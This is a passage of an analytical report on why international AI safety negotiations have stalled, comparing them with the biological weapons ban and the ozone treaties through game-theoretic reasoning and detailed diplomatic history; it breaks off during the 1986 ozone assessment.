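# Why early international AI safety diplomacy stalls, and what unlocked agreement on ozone, climate and biological weapons

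## What counts as agreement, and three explanations of how it is reached

International AI safety diplomacy is the effort of governments to agree on how to manage the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The current effort began in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first in a series of AI summits. South Korea, France and India have hosted later ones, and dozens of governments have signed the summits' statements. After three years, no treaty limits what a state, or a company on its territory, may do with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Talks on AI in weapons have made similarly little progress. On 21 November 2026, UN-backed negotiations in Geneva ended in a softened agreement to keep talking for two more years, according to the Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

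Governments also talked for years about biological weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals and greenhouse gases before any of them accepted binding duties, and those duties differ greatly in strength. To judge what to expect for AI, it helps to know what came just before governments accepted the duties in each case, and whether it was missing when talks failed.

### From declaration to binding duty

The weakest form of agreement is the declaration, a joint political statement that creates no legal duty. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a 1999 glossary of treaty terms, governments often choose the word deliberately to state aspirations without taking on obligations. The guide's example is the Rio Declaration of 1992. Some texts with that title are binding, however, such as Britain and China's 1984 treaty on Hong Kong, which is called a Joint Declaration. A text with that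 title is binding if the parties meant to create legal rights and duties, but their intent can be hard to establish.

A framework convention is a binding treaty that sets aims and procedures and leaves specific limits to later agreements, called protocols. The standard example is the Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer, followed by the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which contains the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for AI treaties, several of which follow this two-step model. The model lets states write firm duties where they already agree and vague ones where they do not. The danger is that the protocols are never agreed, so two scholars the paper cites, José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, advise naming them at the start, with a timetable for negotiating them.

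Signing a treaty is usually not the last step. Where a treaty needs ratification, a signature obliges a state only to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification is the state's formal consent to be bound, and requiring it gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. The treaty enters into force, and so binds the states that have ratified it, once enough of them have done so. This can take many years. The 1969 convention that codifies the law of treaties entered into force in 1980, and a companion treaty of 1986 had still not done so when the United Nations published its guide in 1999.

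From here on, a binding commitment means a duty under a treaty in force that requires a state to do or stop something specific. The one international treaty devoted to AI currently falls short of this because it is not in force and requires little of states. The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of European states that is separate from the European Union, opened this treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. It describes the convention (2026) as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind.

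The convention obliges its parties to "adopt or maintain" measures that keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 excludes most of what a limit on frontier AI would have to cover. The treaty does not cover national defence, and a state need not apply it to work that protects its national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For private companies, each state may either apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures"; Norway chose the principles and Ukraine the other measures. Each party appoints its own overseers, and any party can leave on a little over three months' notice. On a plain reading, a government could meet all these duties while a company on its territory trained a model of any size.

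The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from the Council's member states. The Dutch government's treaty register entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Overheid.nl), lists 21 signatories up to June 2026, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China. The only ratification it lists is the European Union's, in May 2026, which does not count towards the required three because the Union is not a member state of the Council.

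Most of the proposals for a specific duty that Scholefield and colleagues review begin with a threshold on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Above the threshold, developers would need outside checks before they could proceed. The suggested thresholds run from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a ten-thousandfold range, and some proposals add a higher one above which development would stop. Even people who want a limit disagree widely on the number, and they expect to revise whatever they choose as training becomes more efficient.

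### Why states hold back

Each state gains if the others restrain themselves, fears being the only one to do so, and cannot always check what the others are doing. An example with invented numbers shows how these conditions combine.

Two states, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their riskiest AI work. Restraint by either state makes both safer, which is worth 2 to each, but the state that restrains itself loses 3 in income and perhaps military advantage. If both restrain themselves, each gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If neither does, each gets 0. If only A does, A gets 2 − 3 = −1 and B gets 2.

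If A expects B to hold back, A gets 1 by holding back too and 2 by pressing on. If A expects B to press on, A gets −1 by holding back and 0 by pressing on. Pressing on is better by 1 in either case, and B faces the same choice, so both press on and get 0, although both would prefer 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The economist Barrett (1999) observed that problems of international public goods, in their simplest form, resemble it. For climate, Cramton and Stoft argue in *International Climate Games* that because each country is only a small part of the world economy, the temptation to free-ride on the efforts of others dominates and little happens without an agreement.

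A promise does not remove the temptation to cheat. If A and B sign a treaty and B secretly breaks it, B's payoff rises from 1 to 2 and A's falls from 1 to −1. States therefore demand verification, a way to check that others are keeping their promises. Suppose the treaty adds a penalty for cheating, such as a loss of trade. A state then does better by keeping its promise if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than 1, the gain from cheating. With a penalty of 4, inspectors have to catch more than one cheat in four.

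All of this depends on the cost of 3. The table changes only that number. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| Cost of restraint | Both restrain | Only A restrains | Neither restrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | −1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| 5 | −1, −1 | −3, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the cost is 1, a state does better by holding back whether or not the other state does too (3 against 2 if it does, 1 against 0 if it doesn't). Neither state gains by cheating, so verification matters much less. If the cost is 5, both states are worse off under a treaty they both obey than with no treaty. In this example, the states face a prisoner's dilemma only when the cost is above 2 and below 4.

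The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), argued that the two best-known environmental protocols both lay outside that middle range for the United States. He cited American government estimates that the Montreal Protocol would bring the country $3,575 billion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion, in 1985 dollars. If the United States made the same cuts alone, the benefits would fall to $1,373 billion and the cost would stay the same, so the cuts were well worth making even without a treaty. For the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set limits on greenhouse gases for industrialised countries, prominent analyses found that the United States would lose even if every party complied. Sunstein granted that such figures can be disputed and that the agency behind the ozone estimate may have had an interest in a favourable result, but his claim was about what officials believed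 at the time.

The symmetrical example also leaves out differences between states. In the ozone talks, some European governments wanted only a freeze, and developing countries wanted money and extra time. These differences are part of why a treaty was useful even though the largest user of the chemicals would have gained by cutting on its own.

### Three explanations and a rival

The figure of 2 for the benefit of restraint is a belief that governments may not share. The first explanation of how talks get from declarations to limits starts from this point and holds that a shared assessment body has to come first. This is a group of scientists, accepted by the rival governments, that reports on what is known about a risk. Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, whom Scholefield and colleagues quote, call shared scientific understanding a "precondition for progress" on climate change and biodiversity.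 If they are right, events should happen in this order: governments accept the body, the body reports, the most reluctant governments move towards its view of the danger, and negotiators then write limits. Limits agreed without any common assessment would count against the explanation, as would an authoritative assessment that did not change the reluctant governments' positions.

Others expect little progress until something goes badly wrong. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) contains a version of this view for AI, that rapid progress "may only become politically feasible in the event of a crisis". It has to be a focal crisis, one visible enough to turn many governments' attention to the same danger at the same time. On this view, warnings have little effect during a long stall, then the crisis happens, and a binding text follows within a few years at most, with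 support from some of the governments that had been stalling. If negotiators had already settled the substance before the crisis, it can at most have sped up the agreement.

The third explanation is that the few great powers whose consent matters most first reach a deal among themselves, outside the wider negotiation or before it. This eases each state's fear of being the only one to hold back, because the states that most fear each other move together. If this explanation is right, the private deal should come before the general conference, and the conference should adopt a text close to it, whatever the smaller states asked for. In *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* ("Five-year cycle of AI safety talks has brought no progress", November 2026), the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported the AI100 project's judgement that rules on AI risks are possible only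 if the United States and China cooperate. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two governments as moving apart. On this view, that divide would be enough to explain the absence of limits, however good the science.

The main alternative to all three explanations is that states reach agreement when the cost of limits becomes low for the states that matter, as when it falls from 3 to 1 in the example. The cost might fall because a substitute for the product appears, a domestic law already imposes the same limit, or the armed forces no longer want the weapon. If this explanation is right, the cost should fall before governments change their positions, the state whose costs fell first should push hardest, and the treaty should go only about as far as states can go at low cost. Reports and crises may also come before agreement, but where the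 cost stays high they should lead only to declarations.

This rival explanation is Sunstein's account of ozone and climate. In a comment accompanying a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, Daniel Magraw objected that the comparison plays down important differences between the two problems and that cost-benefit analysis is not a reliable method. The explanation also becomes circular if "cheap" means only "worth it, all things considered", because it would then fit every agreement and so explain none. For example, a frightening report could raise the believed benefit of restraint from 2 to 4, making restraint at a cost of 3 worthwhile even for a state acting alone, although the cost had not changed. Testing the explanation therefore requires evidence about the cost itself, such as estimates by industry or governments, dated before the agreement.

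### Why failed talks count as evidence

A study of what produces agreement needs to include failed talks as well as successful treaties, because some plausible cause will have preceded every success. Suppose a scientific report preceded all four successes in a sample, but also six failures. Talks with a report then led to limits four times in ten. If talks without one did about as well, the report made no visible difference.

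Talks count as failed here when governments set out to agree on a specific limit, or on a way to check compliance with one, and no treaty containing it entered into force. Ongoing talks count as failures so far. The stalled years of a regime (the treaties, bodies and habits through which states handle one problem together) also count, even if the regime later succeeded. These years are especially useful for comparison because so much else stayed the same. The ozone negotiations, for example, were at a stalemate through 1984, with largely the same governments arguing over the same chemicals as in 1987, when they reached agreement.

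Sunstein compares Montreal with Kyoto on the same principle. He lists seven features the two problems share. In both, the science gained public recognition only recently, the gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, no country can solve the problem alone, and the United States is a crucial actor. Since the outcomes differed so much, none of the shared features can explain the difference by itself. Magraw's complaint about neglected differences is the standard worry with such comparisons, because they depend on how closely the cases match.

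A factor that is present in the successes and absent from the failures is not necessarily a cause. In the two years or so before the Montreal Protocol, researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, NASA and the World Meteorological Organization published a major assessment, American producers made progress on substitutes, and White House economists concluded that the benefits of controls far outweighed their cost. The timing therefore fits the assessment explanation, the crisis explanation and the rival low-cost explanation equally well. Sunstein also notes that DuPont, the largest producer, was keener to develop substitutes when it expected an international market for them, so the low cost may have been partly a result of the prospect of a treaty.

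Dates therefore need support from other evidence: which governments changed position, how soon after the event, what reasons their officials gave at the time, and whether a similar event elsewhere failed to change a similar government's position. Three older regimes are too few for statistics, so the analysis has to rely mostly on evidence of this kind.

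## The ban on biological weapons, 1925 to 1975

The ban on biological weapons grew out of a treaty about gas. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids the use in war of poison gas and bacteriological methods of warfare, but it lets states make and store both. Gas had caused over a million casualties in the First World War, more than 100,000 of them deaths, according to the history that opens the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*. The protocol dealt with gas and germs together, and governments continued to do so for more than forty years.

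Even the ban on use was partial. In Hansard (1968), the record of British parliamentary debates, the defence minister John Morris explained that some signatories, including Britain and the Soviet Union, had reserved the right to use the weapons in retaliation. Governments that wanted this option had a reason to keep stocks. By the middle of 1969, more than 60 states had joined the protocol, but the United States had not.

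Attempts to ban possession failed. A disarmament conference that ran from 1932 to 1937 could not agree on a ban on production and stockpiling. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union each offered to eliminate chemical and biological weapons, but only as part of plans for general and complete disarmament, which neither came close to carrying out.

### One treaty or two

The talks of the 1960s took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which the United States and the Soviet Union chaired jointly. On 16 July 1968 Fred Mulley, the British minister for disarmament, proposed that the committee deal with chemical and biological weapons separately, starting with biological weapons. A year later, in a White Paper reprinted in Guthrie's *A Chronology of Events Relating to Chemical & Biological Warfare* (2007), the British government explained that going beyond the 1925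 protocol looked harder for chemical weapons and that international opinion on them was less clear.

Britain followed the speech with a working paper in August 1968 and a full draft treaty on 10 July 1969. The first version of the proposal dwelt on the protocol's shortcomings, which risked alienating governments that wanted to protect it. According to a letter from the National Institute for Medical Research (1969) in London, C.G. Hope-Jones, the Foreign Office official mainly responsible for the drafting, had by then agreed that this was a tactical mistake.

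The 1969 draft would have banned biological warfare outright, along with producing the agents and any research aimed at producing them. States would have had three months to destroy their stocks. The draft also provided for limited checking. A state that believed it had been attacked with biological weapons could complain to the UN Secretary-General, who would investigate without delay. A state that only suspected another of making the weapons would have to go to the Security Council.

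Alexei Roshchin, the Soviet representative, called a separate treaty unacceptable, saying it would postpone a chemical ban indefinitely and might even intensify the chemical arms race. In September 1969 the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a draft that covered both chemical and biological weapons. It required states to consult but provided for no investigation. The Soviet worry about delay was partly justified, since no treaty banning chemical weapons opened for signature until 1993.

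The Americans at first took neither side. Their ambassador, James Leonard, told the committee in July 1969 that the United States was not yet sure whether a treaty on biological weapons alone was desirable. When the United States later adopted the British view, it argued that armies had used chemical weapons in modern war and that many states kept them to deter or answer a chemical attack. Those states would not give them up without reliable assurance that others had done the same. Biological weapons posed fewer such difficulties, and the Americans saw no reason to delay a ban on them.

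Most of the committee's other members preferred a single treaty. In August 1970 twelve states outside the two alliances, including India, Mexico and Sweden, asked for chemical and biological weapons to be dealt with together, with both national and international verification. The General Assembly commended this approach later that year, as the United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1971) recounts. More than two years after Mulley's speech, opinion in the wider negotiation was still against the British proposal.

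### Two expert reports

Mulley had also proposed that the Secretary-General commission a report on chemical weapons, to give the committee an international scientific basis for its work. The General Assembly adopted the idea in December 1968 and extended it to biological weapons. The resulting group of 14 experts, including American and Soviet scientists, published its findings on 1 July 1969 as the United Nations' *Chemical and bacteriological (biological) weapons and the effects of their possible use* (1969). The experts warned that the weapons' effects were highly uncertain and that large-scale use could change the environment in lasting and unpredictable ways.

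This was a shared assessment body in the sense defined earlier, and delegates used its work. The preamble to the Soviet draft of September 1969 cited the report's conclusions on the "grave consequences for mankind" of using such weapons. But the Soviet Union cited them to support a combined treaty, while Britain kept arguing for a separate one. The governments did not disagree about the danger, so a report on it could not settle their dispute.

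The dates also suggest that the report was not the source of the British draft. Hope-Jones was reading parts of the draft treaty aloud to a visitor at the end of May 1969, a month before the experts published their report. In July, a member of Parliament asked what instructions the government had given its UN representative as a result of the report. Hansard (1969) records that Mulley began his answer with the draft already before the Geneva committee.

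The World Health Organization, the UN's health agency, convened its own group of consultants. They sent their report to the Secretary-General on 28 November 1969, three days after the United States renounced biological weapons, and the organisation published it in 1970. The Medical Tribune's *UN Report Outlines Dangers In Tear Gas, Defoliant Use* probably described the same report soon after the American announcement. The report it described covered the whole range of chemical and biological weapons, but the newspaper led with the warning that tear gas and defoliants, which the Americans had exempted, could kill and might cause genetic harm.

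Scientists also spoke to the delegates directly. The Geneva committee, by then renamed the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1970), circulated an address by the American geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had discovered in the 1940s that bacteria can crossbreed. These efforts did not change the Soviet Union's position in 1970. Both expert reports covered chemical and biological weapons, but in the 1970s countries agreed on a treaty only for biological weapons.

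### Nerve gas in Utah and Okinawa

In March 1968 sheep died near Dugway Proving Ground, an army test site in Utah, after the army sprayed the nerve agent VX in the open air. A committee of the House of Representatives later concluded that the testing had caused the deaths. In February 1969 a television programme on chemical weapons prompted Richard McCarthy, a congressman from Buffalo, to start pressing the administration for answers. In April the New York Times asked in an editorial why precautions had failed in Utah. By the end of that month Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, had warned the White House that it would come under "increasing fire" and asked for a policy review. The National Security Council, which advises the president on defence and foreign affairs, ordered one on 28 May.

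The better-known accident came after the review had begun. On 18 July newspapers revealed that nerve agent had leaked at an American base on Okinawa, the Japanese island then under American administration, and had injured 24 US personnel. The United States had never confirmed that it kept such weapons there. According to Simonitsch (1969), *Vor einem Verbot der B- und C-Waffen?* ("Towards a ban on biological and chemical weapons?"), members of parliaments from Manila to Bonn grew uneasy and asked whether American forces were storing chemical weapons in their countries too. Within a week the United States promised to remove the gas from Okinawa. On 31 July the West German government admitted that American forces kept a limited stock of chemical weapons in the country. In August the Senate voted 91 to 0 for controls on the transport, foreign storage and open-air testing of chemical and biological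 weapons.

The accidents at Dugway and Okinawa resemble a focal crisis, and they made the subject urgent for the Nixon administration, but both involved chemical weapons. If alarm had determined what governments gave up, chemical weapons should have gone first. The United States kept its chemical weapons, and it moved the Okinawa stock off the island without any treaty requiring it.

### Nixon's renunciation

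The review covered threats, military uses, research, costs and arms control for chemical and biological weapons. Laird wanted to treat the two separately. He told his staff in August 1969 to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare", because it put the Pentagon on the defensive more than necessary. The Pentagon was slow to deliver its part of the study, so the White House had to move the deadline from early September to 5 October. Meanwhile Charles Yost, the American representative at the UN, warned that the delegation would be in considerable difficulty without a settled position, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the State Department's declassified records.

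The council's staff summarized the study in ten pages for a meeting on 30 October. That paper, now public as the Office of the Historian's *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, is the best evidence of how useful officials thought the weapons were. According to the summary, germs were cheap and highly toxic, but commanders could not confine or predict their effects. An attack would take a long time to detect, and a counterattack in kind would take even longer to work. The weapons would probably add nothing in an all-out nuclear war. Lethal biological weapons therefore had "no clearly defined military utility".

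The staff set out four choices, from a full capability down to research for defence only. They rejected a full capability because it would do unacceptable political damage and bring no military advantage. Every agency opposed it except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. Research for defence only was the one choice that would let the United States support the British draft.

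The same paper dealt with chemical weapons, and the comparison shows how differently officials valued the two. The last row gives Nixon's decision.

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Slow, hard to confine or predict | Fast, suited to the battlefield |
| American stocks | Agents that decay and need regular replacement | About 30,000 tons of agent |
| Threat from others | "Unclear, undefined and undetectable" | Soviet capability in Europe greater than the American one |
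| Defence Department's advice | Research for defence only | Keep a smaller stock for retaliation |
| Decision, November 1969 | Renounce all use; dispose of stocks | Renounce first use; keep stocks as a deterrent |

President Nixon announced the decision on 25 November 1969, citing the "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" of biological weapons and the danger of global epidemics. The secret order behind the announcement, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (Office of the Historian, 1969), limited the programme to defensive research but allowed work on offensive aspects of biological agents where defence required it. It also left the armed forces free to use tear gas and herbicides. On 14 February 1970 the White House extended the renunciation to toxins, which are poisons that living organisms make.

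Officials may also have wanted to discourage other countries from acquiring biological weapons. In "Biological warfare", a book review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker found it plausible that American planners feared hostile Third World countries would acquire them as a "poor man's atomic bomb". Secret American field trials had shown that germs could kill on a mass scale. On this reading, the announcement that biological weapons had little military value was misleading, and was meant to persuade poorer states that they were not worth the effort. Tucker added the Vietnam War as another likely factor, since the government was under heavy criticism for using herbicides there and had reason to want a popular gesture.

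The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. Biological weapons, as a second means of killing whole populations, would add little to a large nuclear arsenal but might greatly strengthen a country without one. Washington therefore had reason to want them eliminated everywhere, both because they had little value to the United States and because they could have great value to an enemy.

### The Soviet reversal and the joint draft

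Canada, Sweden and Britain then stated that they had no biological weapons and did not intend to make any, but the Geneva talks made no progress in 1970. On 30 March 1971, the Soviet Union and its allies submitted a draft treaty limited to biological weapons and toxins. The New Zealand newspaper The Press, in *Germ warfare pact nearer* (1971), called it a sudden change after two years of Soviet criticism of the British draft.

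In the *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, written the same day, Guhin told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that Roshchin had earlier hinted at such a shift once the United States ratified the Geneva Protocol. Nixon had promised in November 1969 to send the protocol to the Senate, and Guhin thought the Soviets apparently assumed that ratification was not far off. This is an American reading of Soviet motives, and this report has no Soviet document to confirm it. But it suggests a trade in which the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a combined treaty and expected the United States to accept the ban on using chemical and biological weapons.

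A few weeks later, in the *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger) to President Nixon*, Kissinger reported that the United States would negotiate from the Soviet text because the Soviets had moved so far. It would resist only the clauses implying that the 1925 protocol covered tear gas and herbicides. Unlike the British draft, the Soviet one had no article against using biological weapons. Kissinger did not insist on one, because states barred from possessing the weapons could not use them.

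On 5 August 1971 the United States and seven states of the Soviet bloc submitted separate but identical draft treaties. Britain, which had proposed the treaty, refused to sponsor the draft. CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*, a catalogue of documents and press cuttings, lists reports from the following week that Britain and Canada were seeking changes.

A comparison of the treaty with the August version, in the Office of the Historian's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971), shows what the other members changed. The pledge in Article I gained the words "never in any circumstances", which the British draft had used. Article VII, which promises help to a state endangered by a violation, also comes from the British draft. The twelve states that had wanted a combined treaty obtained firmer wording on continuing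 the talks about chemical weapons, but no deadline. The treaty omits Mexico's proposal to suspend production of the most toxic chemical agents in the meantime. Britain and Canada joined the sponsors of the revised draft on 28 September.

The General Assembly commended the convention on 16 December 1971 by 110 votes to 0. France abstained, partly because it thought the controls were inadequate, and then banned biological weapons under its own law. China had taken no part in the talks, did not sign, and called the convention a sham.

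The treaty opened for signature in Washington, London and Moscow on 10 April 1972, but it could not enter into force until 22 governments, including the American, British and Soviet governments, had ratified it. Nixon sent it to the Senate that August. The Foreign Relations Committee held it back while the dispute over tear gas, herbicides and the Geneva Protocol continued. Late in 1974 the new Ford administration pressed the Senate to approve both treaties, and it did so unanimously on 16 December. The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force on 26 March 1975, almost seven years after Mulley's speech and fifty years after the protocol.

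### What the treaty requires

In Article I, the treaty's central provision, each party undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for protective, preventive or other peaceful purposes. The article also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents. Whether a party may hold an agent therefore depends on the purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to make a vaccine, but a government may not keep tanks of it that no medical need explains. Because Article I has no list of banned organisms and no maximum quantity, new discoveries do not make it obsolete. The lack of fixed limits also means that an outsider who finds anthrax still has to work out why it is there. The treaty leaves out the British draft's ban on research aimed at production.

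Article II gave parties nine months to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful use. American departments certified that they were in full compliance by 26 December 1975, nine months after the treaty took effect.

Under Article V, parties promise to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problems, including through UN procedures, but the article gives no state the right to inspect another's laboratories. Article VI allows a party that finds another in breach to complain to the UN Security Council, with all possible evidence, and obliges every party to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. A suspicious state therefore needs evidence that the treaty gives it no means of collecting. It also needs the Council to act, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, whose ratifications the treaty required, each held a veto there. Britain had wanted the Secretary-General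 to have the power to investigate alleged attacks, but the treaty does not include it.

Kissinger's memorandum gave the American reasons for accepting this. On-site inspection could not work "without also being extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR". All the agencies judged a complaints procedure adequate for biological weapons because the weapons were of questionable use. During 1971, ten other delegations, including Canada, Japan, Sweden and Britain, suggested ways to strengthen the procedures, but the final text did not include routine inspection.

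### How far low military value explains the treaty

The American case closely fits the explanation that states agree to treaties when they have little to give up. By 1971 the United States had already given up its biological weapons, so a treaty would require it to give up almost nothing more. Kissinger told Nixon that the country stood to gain if a treaty held others to a policy it had "already adopted unilaterally". Mexico's delegation drew the opposite lesson from the American decision, suggesting that if states could renounce biological weapons on their own, they could do so at once and keep negotiating a treaty on both chemical and biological weapons.

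Officials recorded their low opinion of biological weapons in October 1969, seventeen months before the Soviet reversal, so they did not invent it to justify a treaty already within reach. The same officials also reviewed chemical weapons, facing the same protests and with the same UN report available. They kept those weapons because they thought them useful, and the negotiators left them out of the treaty.

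Public alarm still played a part. The staff had counted political damage as well as doubtful military value against a biological arsenal, and the protests after Dugway and Okinawa had helped make that damage serious. The embarrassment of keeping the weapons made them easier to give up. It is hard to establish how much each consideration mattered to Nixon, because the papers present them side by side.

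The low value of biological weapons explains less about the Soviet Union, which built a large secret programme in breach of the treaty. Some part of the Soviet state evidently thought the weapons worth having. Moscow gave up little by signing, mainly because nobody could check compliance, and the clearest known reason for its change of position in 1971 is the expected American ratification of the Geneva Protocol. The great-power explanation fits this record better. Two years of argument in the committee and a General Assembly resolution had favoured a combined treaty on chemical and biological weapons. Once Moscow accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons, the two co-chairs produced a common text in four months, and the other governments amended it without restoring the link to chemical weapons.

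## The ozone treaties, 1974 to 1990

In a 1974 paper, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, could destroy ozone in the stratosphere. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. Industry had first adopted CFCs for refrigerators and later used them to propel the contents of many spray cans. The chemicals seemed ideal because they neither burn nor poison people. They are also so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them. Molina and Rowland reasoned that CFCs therefore drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, gives it up to a loose oxygen atom, and can then attack another ozone molecule, so a little chlorine can destroy a great deal of ozone.

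Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. An executive at DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told a Senate panel that the hypothesis was "purely speculative", as Sunstein recounts. According to Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone*, a blog essay, DuPont said in 1975 that it would give up CFCs only if scientists around the world agreed on the danger and regulators acted.

### The American aerosol ban and the World Plan of Action

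American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half in a short time, before their government acted. Congress relied on the National Academy of Sciences to judge the theory of ozone depletion. According to *Ozone Depletion Revisited*, a 1981 article in the AEI Journal on Government and Society, the academy reported its first findings in 1976 and 1977, and Congress amended the Clean Air Act soon afterwards. The amendment let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that might "reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and, through it, human health. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, his 2005 testimony to a Senate committee, Richard Benedick stressed how low this standard of proof was. Benedick became the chief American negotiator on ozone in 1985, so he was recalling events as a participant with a case to defend.

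In 1978 the EPA banned CFCs as propellants in all but essential aerosols, and American aerosol production fell by nearly 95%. The ban cost little, partly because shoppers were already buying fewer aerosol cans. Aerosols were also the easiest use of CFCs to give up, much easier than air conditioning and refrigeration, which American regulators left alone.

International work began with research. In 1977 a meeting convened by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) agreed on a World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer. UNEP also set up a Coordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer, where scientists and officials reviewed the evidence together. This gave governments something close to a shared assessment body ten years before they agreed on limits, but neither the plan nor the committee required them to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1981 the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather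 agency, published the first international scientific report listed in a chronology by NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency. In 1985 governments still could not agree on any cuts.

### The Toronto Group, the Community and the Vienna Convention

Norway brought together a group of like-minded governments in 1980, and in January 1982 a UNEP working group began drafting a treaty. The governments that wanted controls became known as the Toronto Group. According to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), its members came from Canada, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Sweden and the United States.

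The United States was at first an uncertain member. President Reagan's administration was sceptical of new restrictions, and in 1982 American delegates suggested that they would not have banned CFCs in aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they knew by then. The position changed in 1983, apparently in part because William Ruckelshaus had replaced Ann Gorsuch as head of the EPA. The United States then asked other countries to ban CFCs in aerosols, as it had already done. Sunstein points out that such a treaty would have benefited Americans at little or no extra cost.

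The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, opposed the ban. Its members still made large quantities of CFCs for spray cans, and since the American ban they had overtaken the United States in CFC emissions. The Community preferred a ceiling on production capacity, which its members had already accepted. European factories were running well below capacity, so the ceiling left them room to grow. Each side was proposing a policy it had already adopted, so most of the burden would have fallen on the other.

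European governments also had close ties to their producers. Britain earned substantial foreign exchange from exporting CFCs, and its government listened to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest makers. Benedick recalled that company executives often served on official delegations, and that his team once found a Community negotiating instruction drafted on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem. European officials also objected on scientific grounds. When the Americans raised a new theory in 1985 that ozone might collapse suddenly, European leaders accused them of "scare-mongering".

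The working group could not agree on controls, so it proposed a framework convention, a model that climate negotiators later copied. According to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, 28 countries attended the Vienna conference of March 1985. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer commits its parties to research, monitoring and exchanging information. It also directs them to take "appropriate measures" against harmful activities, but it does not limit any chemicals.

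The Toronto Group also obtained a resolution, adopted along with the convention, that authorised UNEP to open negotiations on a protocol. Governments had therefore committed themselves to discussing limits two months before the hole in the ozone layer became public, the event that many accounts credit with starting the discussion.

### The hole and the 1986 assessment

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published measurements from Halley Bay in the journal *Nature*. Ozone over the station in September and October, the Antarctic early spring, was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. The layer recovered towards the end of each spring, but the seasonal loss had apparently accelerated since 1979. The three researchers had hesitated to publish because the figures seemed implausible. American and Japanese satellites had passed over the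 region without raising an alarm because programmers had set their computers to reject readings so far below the models' predictions.

The hole was alarming partly because chlorine over Antarctica had been rising for decades, from a natural level of about 0.6 parts per billion, without visible effect. Ozone collapsed once the concentration passed about two parts per billion, a threshold no model had predicted. In the same year the British government, which still opposed strict controls, stopped financing the Antarctic research, and the American chemical manufacturers' association paid for it instead. According to Benedick, the companies hoped to avoid controls but wanted the uncertainty settled either way.

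Scientists were meanwhile completing a much larger study, which NASA and NOAA had launched in 1984 with WMO, UNEP, the German research ministry, the Commission of the European Communities and others. About 150 scientists of various nationalities worked on it for more than a year. The study, NOAA's *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* (1985), appeared in 1986 in three volumes, with nearly 1,100 pages of text. The Commission was the Community's own executive, so its sponsorship made it harder for European governments to dismiss the study as American alarmism.

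Sunstein, drawing on Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), reports the conclusion that continued growth in CFCs would produce large losses of ozone. According to Benedick, however, the models predicted no global depletion for at least twenty years if emissions stayed at existing levels. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes, where most people in the industrialised countries live, and the available readings of ultraviolet radiation at the ground had fallen.

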